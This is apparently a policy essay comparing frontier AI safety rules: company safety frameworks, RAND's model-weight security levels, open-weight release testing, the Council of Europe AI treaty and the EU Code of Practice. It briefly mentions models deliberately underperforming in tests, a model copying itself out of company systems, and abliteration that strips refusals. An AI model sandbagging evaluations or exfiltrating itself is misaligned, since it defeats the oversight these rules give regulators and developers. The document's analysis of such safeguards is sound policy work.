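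Publication at least let readers compare the old and new versions line by line. Version 3.0 also made some things easier to check by introducing the regular Risk Reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of safety goals against which Anthropic grades its own progress. Outside experts must review the Risk Reports only under certain conditions, which none of Anthropic's models met in February 2026. These additions did not restore the promise to pause, which the Future of Life Institute was still asking Anthropic to reinstate in July.

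A minimum standard that required companies only to publish a framework and follow it would not have prevented the rewrite, because Anthropic changed its framework before it had to act on it. Supporters of a minimum standard reply that the law can also specify what a framework must contain and penalise companies that depart from it. Two jurisdictions had started to do this by the end of 2025. In California, a large developer must comply with its own framework or risk a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Under the EU's code of practice, a company must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that its model has not yet reached, so a company that drops thresholds as its models pass them must still set a higher one.

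Penalties work only if the frameworks are precise. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would count as violating a framework in California. A regulator could hardly fine a company for not doing something it said it "may consider". Penalties may also make companies more cautious about what they promise, since every detailed commitment is a possible liability. Anthropic and OpenAI already publish separate documents for regulators alongside their voluntary frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues judged Anthropic's voluntary framework to be more comprehensive than its regulatory document. If fines apply only to the regulatory document, a company can weaken the more ambitious promises in its voluntary framework at no legal risk.

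The required contents of a framework therefore matter more than the size of the fine. A reasonable minimum would include the risk domains, a measurable threshold for each that the company's models have not yet reached, the tests, the safeguards, the person who decides, and the conditions for stopping. Most of these already appear in several published frameworks, so governments would not have to invent them.

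The conditions for stopping would be the hardest to agree on, because companies have retreated furthest there. But a common rule would weaken the excuse that competitors are not bound. OpenAI's leaders now make a similar argument for shared capability limits, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Governments could also require notice before a company weakens its framework. Under the thirty-day rule in California and New York, outsiders may learn of the change only after the company has released a model that the old version would have held back.

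## 2024 onwards: protecting model weights from theft

Most safeguards in a safety framework work only while the developer controls the model. Anthropic's classifiers, for example, can block a dangerous answer only when the request passes through the company's systems. A thief can run a stolen copy elsewhere, where the company cannot monitor it or take it back. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests is little help, because the thief can retrain it to comply. Theft also undermines a developer's decision not to release a dangerous model.

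Model weights are valuable because they let a thief skip the cost of training. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone with the weights needs only the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run it. RAND put the running cost at less than half a cent for about 750 words. The report also counts at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

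Weights are easier to guard than ideas. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so a developer has some chance of noticing when someone tries to copy them out of its systems. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that someone can share some of the know-how behind a model in a brief conversation. Protecting weights therefore won't stop a rival with enough computing power from building a similar model.

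### RAND's five levels

RAND proposed five security levels, SL1 to SL5, and defined each by the attackers it should stop. It interviewed about 30 experts, most of them from AI companies, the security industry and government, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to an armed break-in. With the experts' help, it estimated how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker. It generally placed each defence at the lowest level where attackers could plausibly use the method that the defence blocks. Each level also includes everything in the levels below it.

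| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Commercial security products, multi-step logins, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few people with access, software that makes copying hard, well-funded test break-ins, two independent layers of defence |
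| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, hardware that shields weights during use, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND also warns that its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. If a law required "SL3", someone would therefore have to turn the list into a test that an auditor could apply.

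### What it would take to reach SL5

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, describe what a developer would need to reach the top security level. They wrote this preliminary draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security engineers from AI companies. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

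The developer would have to move training, research and internal use onto a network with no outside connections. It would keep the weights in enclaves, each inside a single building, with a physical limit on how fast data can leave. Larger transfers would have to go on encrypted disks or similar media, which might make it impossible to train one model across several data centres. The buildings would have to meet American standards for facilities that hold classified information, including shielding against stray radio signals. Staff with unescorted access would need the strictest of five grades of vetting and would work in pairs. The developer would also need chips with security features that current chips lack and that chipmakers take years to add.

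The draft doesn't include a total cost, but time may be as big an obstacle as money. The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and argues that they must start on the buildings and chips now. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help.

The design suits a company that uses its best model mainly for its own research, but not one that offers the model to customers over the internet. RAND called for more research on how to serve customers at SL5. This level is therefore unrealistic as a worldwide minimum for now.

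SL4 and SL5 also pose a diplomatic problem, because the attackers they are meant to stop work for governments, perhaps including some that would sign the standard. RAND adds that companies will find it much harder to secure their weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating against domestic targets. SL3 is a more plausible minimum because it covers criminals and insiders, whom every government has a reason to stop.

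### How the texts word the duty

The early texts set no required level of security for model weights. The White House and Seoul commitments covered unreleased weights but did not specify which attackers a company had to withstand. The Hiroshima Code refers to an "appropriately secure environment" but does not specify this either. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders and outsiders, but lets them choose the measures.

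The EU came closest to setting a specific security level. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) would have required companies to meet "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent". They would have had to stop insiders, both human and AI, and well-resourced non-state attackers. The draft also mentioned SL4 and SL5 as higher goals, and it covered unreleased training code, training data and algorithmic insights.

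The final *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) dropped the SL3 requirement. Each company instead defines its own "Security Goal", which specifies the attackers it intends to stop. The goal must still include insiders and non-state outside attackers, but no longer has to include well-resourced ones. The Code now cites RAND's report only as an example of guidance. A company must tell the EU's AI Office how far its measures align with such guidance, but doesn't have to reach any particular level.

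The final text still lists specific measures in an appendix, including a register of every device that stores the weights, encryption, background checks on staff who might get access, and barriers to stop a model from copying itself out of the company's systems. A company that does not follow one of these measures must use an alternative that achieves the same objective. One item, hardware that protects weights during use, is on RAND's SL4 list, though the Code requires it only "as appropriate". The appendix omits some SL3 measures, such as decoy systems to catch intruders and two independent layers of defence.

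An inspector could check many of these measures one by one, which is an advantage over a bare reference to SL3. But without a common level, two companies with equally dangerous models can set different goals and both comply.

### What outsiders know about actual security

Most of what the public knows about security comes from the developers. According to a 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported stronger security for new models that might help someone make a biological weapon. In its 2026 report on know-how, RAND wrote only that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" measures like those at its lower security levels. The task force's target date implies that no developer had reached SL5 by March 2026.

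Outside assessments reveal little about how well companies protect their model weights. In the study by Wang and colleagues, weight security scored lowest of the White House promises, and none of the 16 companies got full marks. But the study scored only public documents, and companies have good reason to publish little about their defences.

A company that has reported no theft of its model weights may be secure, or it may not know that a theft has occurred. RAND notes that the most advanced intruders usually go undetected for years.

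The AI Office can learn more than the public because companies must describe their security goal and measures in the full model report they give it. They must also include any available outside security reviews, but the Code calls for regular outside reviews only where a company's own expertise is inadequate.

A minimum standard could instead require an independent evaluator to test the defences and publish the level it confirmed, while keeping the details confidential. Governments would first have to agree on a test for each level, and the disagreement among RAND's experts suggests they could do this up to about SL3.

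### Open-weight models

A worldwide duty to guard weights would have little effect on companies that publish theirs. DeepSeek published R1's weights, and Mistral is well known for open-weight models. Bengio and colleagues found in November 2025 that such models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. Under the EU's Code, the duty to protect a model ends once the developer publishes its weights.

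The Code also exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are available for download. If open-weight models stay less than a year behind closed ones, the duty to protect a closed model could end within about a year of its release. The company that publishes the most capable weights, wherever it is based, would in effect decide which models other developers have to protect.

The remaining question is whether a company should have to test a model before publishing its weights. The case for an exemption rests mainly on the benefits of openness. Researchers can inspect open-weight models and reproduce each other's results, and developers can adapt them without the original company's permission. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) cite a surge in contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America on the software site GitHub. GitHub indirectly attributes this surge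 to open AI tools. They acknowledge that evidence on the economic value of advanced open-weight models is limited, and that nobody had seen widespread catastrophic misuse of such a model as of July 2025. A testing duty could also favour the richest closed developers if smaller companies struggled to pay for the tests.

One reason to test a model before releasing its weights is that nobody can undo the release. If a developer discovers a dangerous ability in a closed model, it can add a filter or withdraw the model, but it can't do either for copies that people have already downloaded. Built-in safeguards are also easy to remove. Bengio and colleagues report that further training on fewer than 100 examples can reverse attempts to make models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. Filtering dangerous topics out of the training data seems to work better. Modified open-weight image generators have already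 become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Licences offer weak protection too. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models served Chinese military purposes although their licence prohibited it.

Özcan and colleagues propose a compromise in which a company may publish a model's weights only if it has credible evidence that it can control the risks. I think this is the better rule for the few models above a high compute threshold, because a company can still publish after a delay but can't take back weights it has already published. The delay need not be long, since the EU's Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations.

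The tests would have to reflect what users can do with the weights. Some users will remove the model's refusals, so evaluators should do the same before measuring its abilities. They should also compare the results with those of models already available for download, because a new model that adds no dangerous ability adds little risk. The Code partly addresses this by requiring a company to make its safeguards robust enough for the way it plans to release the model, including against attempts to train them away.

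There is little international agreement to build on. Özcan and colleagues found no common standard for deciding when to publish weights, so one company can release a model whose weights another would consider too dangerous to publish. China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to open and closed models, but they focus on issues such as content control and intellectual property.

In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (November 2026), as published on the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' page, developers "acknowledge the risk posed by the removal or circumvention of safeguards, including abliteration". Abliteration means editing a model's weights so that it stops refusing requests. The developers also recognise the importance of addressing this risk while preserving the benefits of open-weight models for research, innovation and safety. Mistral and Hugging Face signed, but no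 Chinese developer did. The wording on safeguards is weaker than elsewhere in the declaration, where the developers "commit" to disclosing known risks and building ways to shut models down. They did not commit to any test before publishing weights, or to protecting unreleased weights from theft.

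## September 2024: what the Council of Europe treaty left out

The White House, Hiroshima and Seoul texts are all voluntary. The first AI treaty designed to bind states under international law is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. It comes from the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union. Negotiators dropped several firm obligations from the treaty, and the usual explanation is that too many governments had to agree. If that is right, a worldwide minimum standard for frontier developers would probably lose firm obligations too.

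### Who negotiated the treaty and where it stands

In 2019 a committee began studying whether such a treaty was feasible, and in 2022 a second committee began drafting it. According to the Council of Europe, its member states negotiated the treaty with the EU, five observers (Canada, the Holy See, Japan, Mexico and the United States) and six other countries (Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Israel, Peru and Uruguay). China, India and the countries of Africa did not take part.

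The treaty opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, on the Dutch government's treaty register at Overheid.nl, lists 21 signatories as of 23 October 2026. Fifteen are European countries, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. Five are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. The other is the EU, and none of its member states has signed separately.

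Signatories are not bound until they ratify and the treaty enters into force. Only the EU has ratified, on 15 May 2026, after the European Parliament voted for the treaty by 455 to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The treaty needs five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members, followed by a wait of just over three months. It is therefore not in force in December 2026, and could not have taken effect before February 2027 even if four more signatories had ratified the day after the October count.

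### How the wording changed

Four drafts show how three provisions changed before the final text. The committee's chair proposed the *Zero Draft* (Council of Europe, 2022) in June 2022 and the *Revised Zero Draft* (Council of Europe, 2023) in January 2023. The *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Council of Europe, 2023) followed in July. In December the Council of Europe (2023) published a draft with alternative options for the most disputed clauses, and it opened the final text for signature in September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024).

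| Text | Private companies | National security | Moratoriums and bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Covers "public or private actors" alike | Excludes only national defence | Lists practices that "shall be banned"; parties must also make other bans possible |
| January 2023 | Same | Same | No list; parties must "provide for the possibility" of a ban |
| July 2023 | Covers all AI that could interfere with human rights, without mentioning companies | No separate exemption, but parties may use limits their laws already allow | Parties must "put in place mechanisms" for a ban |
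| December 2023 | Three options, two of them more lenient on companies | Four options, three of them limited to "essential" interests | Same as July |
| Final text | Parties must "address risks and impacts" from companies | Exempts "national security interests" and excludes defence | Parties must "assess the need" for a ban |

The change on companies is the best documented. In June 2023 the news site Euractiv described an "American-led push to exclude private companies" (*EU's AI ambitions at risk as US pushes to water down*). By January 2024 the talks had stalled. The United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom were threatening not to sign a treaty that applied to companies, according to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024). They wanted the treaty to cover a country's companies only if its government opted in. The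 European Commission, which negotiated for the EU, wanted to cover companies by default and offered to let governments opt out as a compromise.

The final text falls between these positions. A party must apply the treaty to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, it must declare whether it will apply the treaty's principles and obligations directly or take "other appropriate measures". Because no party may ignore companies altogether, *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us*, a post on the political science blog The Loop, counts regulation of the private sector among the treaty's achievements. Norway has chosen direct application, the EU will apply the obligations through its AI Act, and Ukraine has chosen other measures. The United States has made no declaration and does not need to until it ratifies.

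Two small edits made a large difference to the national security exemption. Most of the December options exempted a party's activities that protected "essential" national security interests, "if" those activities complied with international law. The final text drops "essential", so more activities qualify. It also replaces "if" with "with the understanding that", which makes it less clear whether a government that breaks international law loses the exemption.

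It is also less clear who wanted these edits. *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, published by the civil-liberties group Statewatch, cites a press report that the United States had asked for closed drafting sessions "to avoid countries’ positions becoming public". The request probably wasn't the only reason for secrecy, but it means that most of what outsiders know about each country's position comes from leaks. *EU AI convention must not contain rights carve outs*, from the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, points out that the EU's AI Act has a similar exemption, so the interest in one was not purely American.

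The clause on bans was weakened the most. The June 2022 draft would have banned public authorities from using biometric data to identify people or infer their emotions, and banned anyone from using certain kinds of social scoring to decide who gets essential services. The chair dropped the list in January 2023, after governments, companies and campaigners had commented on the first draft. The final clause requires governments only to consider whether to ban a harmful use, so a government that decides against a ban has still complied with it. No published account identifies who objected to the original list.

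The final text also dropped other provisions that would have been useful in a minimum standard for frontier developers. The first two drafts required parties to impose duties on "artificial intelligence providers", including record-keeping and measures to reduce risk. The July and December drafts would have obliged parties to require, "where appropriate", the publication of information about how risks were handled. The December draft also included a bracketed article on protecting whistleblowers. The testing clause, however, became slightly stronger, because it now covers significantly modified systems as well as new ones.

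### What a party would have to do

The obligations in the final text fall on states. Each party must adopt or maintain measures that protect human dignity, equality, privacy and democratic processes wherever AI could threaten them. People whose rights an AI system significantly affects must be able to complain to an authority and to get enough information to contest the system's decisions. Each party must also have measures to identify and reduce risks, and must report on its progress within two years of joining and regularly after that.

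The measures can be "legislative, administrative or other", so a party may not need a new law. A party that already has privacy and anti-discrimination laws could use them to meet some of its obligations, and one that chose "other appropriate measures" for companies would have even more freedom.

Some of this resembles the five candidate duties. Parties must require testing before a system's first use "where appropriate", and they must ensure "adequate transparency". But the treaty does not define frontier developers, by a compute threshold or otherwise, and addresses no duties to them. It does not require anyone to publish a safety framework, guard model weights or report a serious incident by a deadline.

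The gap is wider because the treaty does not apply to research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Much of what the frontier duties are meant to cover happens before release, when a developer tests a model during training, protects its unreleased weights and decides whether to stop.

Dilution explains only part of what the treaty left out, because even the June 2022 draft had no capability thresholds and no duty to protect weights. That draft responded to concerns about surveillance, discrimination and interference in elections, and it predates ChatGPT's release. If the EU had won every argument about private companies, the treaty would have covered OpenAI and Mistral much more firmly, but it still would not have specified what they must do about a model that could help someone make a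 biological weapon.

### Did wide membership weaken the treaty?

The Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe's draft AI Treaty* argues that the more rigid a human-rights treaty is, the fewer states tend to ratify it, so negotiators must trade off strong obligations against a large membership. The Council of Europe treaty looks like a good example, because the five countries that threatened to stay out all signed after getting a more flexible clause on companies. The same worry applies to the softened wording in the declarations of autumn 2026.

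But the number of countries probably didn't matter. The pressure over companies came mainly from those five, led by the United States. One of them, the United Kingdom, is a full member of the Council of Europe, so a treaty negotiated only among Europeans would have met some of the same resistance. Statewatch recounts that the EU also wanted to finish its own AI Act first, and that the Commission told EU countries in August 2022 to refrain from further negotiation. National Law Review's *Heavyweight Fight, Did the US or EU KO the AI Treaty?* blames the weaker text on the rivalry between the US and the EU. A negotiation between just those two might have produced a similar text.

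The softer wording has not produced a large membership either. More than two years after the treaty opened, the concessions have led to signatures, but none of the five countries has ratified it. Ratification can be slow, and some may still ratify.

A floor for frontier developers would be a much narrower bargain. The treaty covers any AI system that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, whether it belongs to a hospital, an employer or a benefits office. Much of it also restricts what governments themselves may do, which gives many ministries a reason to ask for an exception. A frontier floor would bind perhaps a dozen companies on five duties. A government gives up little of its own freedom when it requires a developer to publish a safety framework, and a national-security exemption would do less damage to a rule about publication than to a rule about surveillance.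 (It could still do a lot of damage if it let a developer skip testing for any model it built for the military.)

The treaty talks are less encouraging about duties on private companies, which the United States resisted in Strasbourg and which would make up almost all of a minimum standard for frontier developers. Negotiating among fewer countries would not solve this, because most of the companies concerned are American. The United States may have objected to the treaty's very broad scope rather than to specific safety duties, since three American states have adopted such duties. But those states cannot sign treaties, and the federal government has shown little interest in one. China was absent from the talks, so they provide no evidence of what it would accept.

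The treaty is therefore weak evidence that any agreement with many members must be vague, and better evidence that the United States will resist international obligations on its companies, however many other countries are involved.

### A text that governments could tighten later

Before the text was final, more than 90 civil-society organisations, along with prominent academics, signed an open letter against both exemptions, according to AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decisions. After the committee finished its work, the Center for AI and Digital Policy complained that the text "did not fully reach the AI systems that have the greatest impact", meaning those in the private sector. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) lists EU institutions and UN representatives among the other critics of a narrower scope.

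The Council of Europe's own Parliamentary Assembly (PACE), whose members come from national parliaments, also criticised the treaty. It unanimously adopted an opinion that called the separate treatment of companies "a significant loophole", and it urged member states to apply the treaty to companies in full. Enforcement is also weak, as commentators argue in Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights*. The treaty's Conference of the Parties can discuss problems and make recommendations, but the articles that set it up do not let it fine or suspend a party that ignores its recommendations.

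Defenders accept much of this and still think the treaty was worth having. The Global Public Policy Institute, a think tank, describes both exemptions as key compromises but also calls the treaty a milestone because it is the first binding one on AI. The Parliamentary Assembly hoped that the Conference of the Parties would interpret the text in a way that let its meaning develop over time.

The text gives them some support. The treaty is already a floor, because any party may go further than it requires. The conference can consider amendments and additions, and the preamble allows for "further instruments to address specific issues". Governments could therefore add duties for frontier developers in a supplementary agreement, with a compute threshold and a deadline for reporting incidents, without reopening the arguments over policing or welfare.

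Supplementing the treaty would be easier than starting from nothing, since the parties would already have a secretariat, regular meetings and a habit of reporting to each other. But the conference of the parties cannot meet until the treaty is in force, and a supplement would probably bind only the countries that chose to join it. A party may also change its declaration on private companies "at any time", so a government that begins by applying the treaty to them in full could later fall back on "other appropriate measures".

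## July 2025: the EU Code of Practice compared with Seoul and Hiroshima

The Council of Europe treaty still needs ratifications, but the European Union already has binding duties for frontier developers. Since 2 August 2025, the AI Act has required companies whose general-purpose models fall in its top class to evaluate those models, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and keep their cybersecurity adequate. Systemic risks are those that come from the abilities of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm. The Act sets out these duties in a few lines, so a company can't tell from them how much testing is enough.

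The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, written by independent experts and published on 10 July 2025, is more detailed than the Seoul and Hiroshima documents. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to every developer of general-purpose models. The third, on safety and security, applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

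Signing the Code is voluntary. A company that signs and follows it can use it to show that it complies with the Act. Other companies must show compliance by other means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that even full adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The Act is therefore the binding minimum, and the Code is one officially approved way to meet it.

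### The ten commitments

The safety and security chapter has ten commitments, roughly in the order a company would use them. Under commitment 1, the company writes a safety framework that sets out tiers of risk, the safeguards each tier requires and the points during training at which it will run quick tests. It also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far, which is more than companies promised at Seoul. The company reviews the framework at least once a year. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, gets an unredacted copy within five business days of each update.

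Commitment 2 is to identify the risks. Every signatory must assess four of them:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents that the model makes easier or worse;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation, where someone uses the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

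The company must also look for other systemic risks. The Code suggests examples, including major accidents, threats to privacy and the concentration of power. The company then writes scenarios for how each risk could lead to harm.

Under commitment 3, the company analyses each risk by gathering outside information, testing the model, and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a label such as "moderate". Testers must try to bring out everything the model can do, match the skill of the people who might misuse it, and guard against the model deliberately performing badly in tests.

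Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than another model that has already been through the process or the company searches early and still can't find a qualified evaluator. In the second case, the company must treat its own results as less certain. After release, the company must give some independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. If these evaluators follow certain rules, the company may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings.

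Under Commitment 4, the company compares its results with its risk tiers, adds a safety margin, and continues to develop, release or use the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and where necessary restrict, withhold or recall the model. This is the strictest rule in the chapter, but it also gives companies the most freedom, because each one defines "acceptable" for itself, though it must justify that definition to the AI Office.

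Commitments 5 and 6 cover the safeguards. Commitment 5 is about the model's behaviour and who can use it. A company might filter its training data, block dangerous requests or widen access gradually, and its measures have to withstand attempts to get around them. Commitment 6 is about protecting the weights from theft.

Under Commitment 7, a company should send the AI Office a model report by the day of release. The company explains in the report why it considers the risks acceptable and what could make that judgement wrong. It includes the test results and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so officials can check the company's interpretation of the results. In most cases, the company must update the report on its most capable models at least every six months. The AI Office may let a company that acts in good faith deliver the full report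 up to 15 business days late if it sends a shorter one first, so a model can be on sale before officials have seen all the evidence.

The remaining commitments apply throughout. Under commitment 8, the company assigns responsibility for risk at every level. For example, it can give the job of monitoring risk to an executive who does not also run research or products. Commitment 9 requires the company to report serious incidents to the AI Office within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Under commitment 10, the company keeps records for at least ten years after release. It also publishes summaries of its framework and model reports, but only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks.

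### The three instruments side by side

| Element | Hiroshima Code (2023) | Seoul commitments (2024) | EU Code (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Write and disclose risk management policies, with no thresholds | Publish a framework with thresholds for intolerable risk | Write a framework with measurable tiers and give the AI Office an unredacted copy |
| Testing | Test for risks before and after release | Assess risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training | Assess at least four risks fully before release, with quick tests throughout |
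| Outside evaluation | Use outside testers as well as the company's own | Use outside red-teaming and explain what part outsiders play, if any | Required, with two exceptions |
| Incident reporting | Report to governments, industry and others, with no deadline | Only a promise to "work toward information sharing" | Report to the AI Office by fixed deadlines |
| Weight security | An "appropriately secure environment" | "Robust security controls" for unreleased weights | A goal that the company sets, plus a list of measures |
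| Public disclosure | A transparency report for every significant new release | The framework, how the company applies it, and each model's abilities and limits | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| Internal governance | Governance policies, with no set roles | Assign roles, responsibilities and resources | Assign responsibilities at every level, including the board |
| Consequence of breach | None in the text, though the OECD may remove a company from its list | Public criticism | Possible fines under the AI Act |

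Departing from the EU Code is not in itself an offence. Companies can be fined for breaking the AI Act, by up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

The EU Code covers few subjects that the older texts left out. It mostly adds detail, deadlines and an authority that receives the documents.

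Public disclosure is the exception, where the EU Code is weaker than its predecessors. A signatory could tell the AI Office everything about a new model and give the public only a short summary. This is partly justified, because companies will share test details and security measures with a regulator that they would never publish. But most countries have no equivalent of the AI Office. They would get less information from a worldwide standard copied from the EU Code than the Hiroshima Code already recommends that companies publish.

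### One release under each instrument

Suppose a developer has trained a model above the EU's compute threshold and plans to sell access to it in Europe. Early tests suggest that the model can break into a typical medium-sized company's computer network without help, a result that crosses the hacking threshold in the developer's framework.

Under the Hiroshima Code, the developer should test further, bring in outsiders, reduce the risk and publish a transparency report when it releases the model. It should not release a model in a way that poses "substantial" risks, but the developer decides what counts as substantial.

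The Seoul commitments require a developer to apply the safeguards it promised and not to release a model if they can't bring the risk back below the developer's own threshold. The developer should also give trusted bodies, such as its home government, details that it can't publish, "as appropriate", according to AGORA's copy of the text. No outside body checks the decision, and the developer could instead raise the threshold and publish its reasons.

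The EU Code requires much more work. The developer must assess the other three specified risks as well as hacking, and have a qualified outsider test the model. If the developer finds the hacking risk unacceptable, it must delay the release, add a safeguard such as limiting access to vetted users, and repeat the assessment. It then sends the AI Office the model report and any available reports from the outside evaluators. If the model later contributes to a serious break-in, the developer must report the incident within five days of learning that the model was involved.

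The developer doesn't need permission to release the model in any of the three cases. The AI Office gets the evidence at about the time customers get the model, so if the developer has set its risk tiers too high, officials will usually have to challenge them after the release. A developer that hasn't signed the Code would still have to show under the Act that it had evaluated the model and reduced the risks, but it could choose its own methods.

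### Industry habit or European invention?

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on where the Code's contents come from. It compares the safety and security measures in the Code's third draft with public documents from more than a dozen companies, including safety frameworks and model reports. For most of the measures, it found relevant passages from at least five companies.

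This suggests that the Code mostly covers subjects leading developers had already written about. But five companies out of more than a dozen can still be a minority, and a relevant passage shows only that a company addressed the subject, not that it did what the draft would require. The researchers warn that their report does not indicate legal compliance. They also studied a draft with 16 safety and security commitments, while the final text has ten. Companies addressed most subjects but, as SaferAI's low scores for their frameworks also suggest, rarely in the detail that the Code requires.

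The regulator's role is more distinctively European. A company can write a framework or hire an outside tester on its own, but it can't create an authority with power to demand unredacted documents and impose fines. Governments that dislike the AI Act could therefore adopt much of the Code's content and enforce it in their own way. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, suggested in July 2025 that the safety chapter could shape expectations worldwide as a minimum standard of practice.

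But most of the practice behind the Code is American. The study's summary names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. A government in Beijing or New Delhi might reasonably see the Code as American company practices enforced with European penalties, and the list of signatories would not change that view.

### Who signed and who refused

In September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Most of the others are European companies that train smaller models or build products on AI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign any of it.

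No well-known Chinese developer was on the list, and there is no sign that one had joined by early December 2026. The three Chinese companies that signed at Seoul and the Korean and Emirati signatories are all missing. Nine of the 20 companies that made the Seoul commitments have accepted the EU's safety chapter, and all nine are American, Canadian or French. Five of the 12 companies that Epoch AI credits with models above the EU's compute threshold have accepted the chapter.

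Chinese developers also did not sign a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, though Meta did. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026) argues that if they sign EU codes to win European customers, China may restrict the export of their most advanced model weights, but if they don't, they face higher compliance costs in Europe and have less say over its rules. This is speculative, but distrust of Brussels may not be the only obstacle to their signing.

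xAI declared that it "supports AI safety", according to The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. Outlook Business (2025) reported that the company considered the transparency and copyright rules harmful. xAI's complaint of overreach was about copyright, which is not among the five candidate duties. Its partial signature is therefore fairly good news for a minimum standard, because a company that objected to much of the Code still accepted the chapter on severe risks.

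Meta's refusal to sign the Code is a bigger problem. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. The American government objected too, accusing the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

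Meta has a point about uncertainty, because following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance and many measures depend on words such as "appropriate" and "state of the art". It also has a point about outside evaluation, since Article 55 of the Act requires companies to evaluate their models but does not say that outsiders must do it. Yet Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, described testing by external experts as an obligation under the Act, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

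Supporters can reply that the Code limits the burden on developers. Small companies may send shorter reports, one report can cover several related models, and a model that is no riskier than an earlier one needs no outside evaluation. The mapping study also suggests that large developers had already begun much of this work. Supporters can also reply that signing is voluntary, but this argument is weaker because Bertuzzi expected signatories to face less scrutiny and smaller fines, which puts some pressure on developers to sign.

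The complaint about burden is therefore weak for companies as rich as Meta. The complaint about overreach is partly right as a reading of the Act, but that does not make outside evaluation a bad rule. Without outside evaluation, the AI Office would depend heavily on tests that companies design and run on their own models.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office could not enforce these duties in their first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order companies to correct problems and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains.

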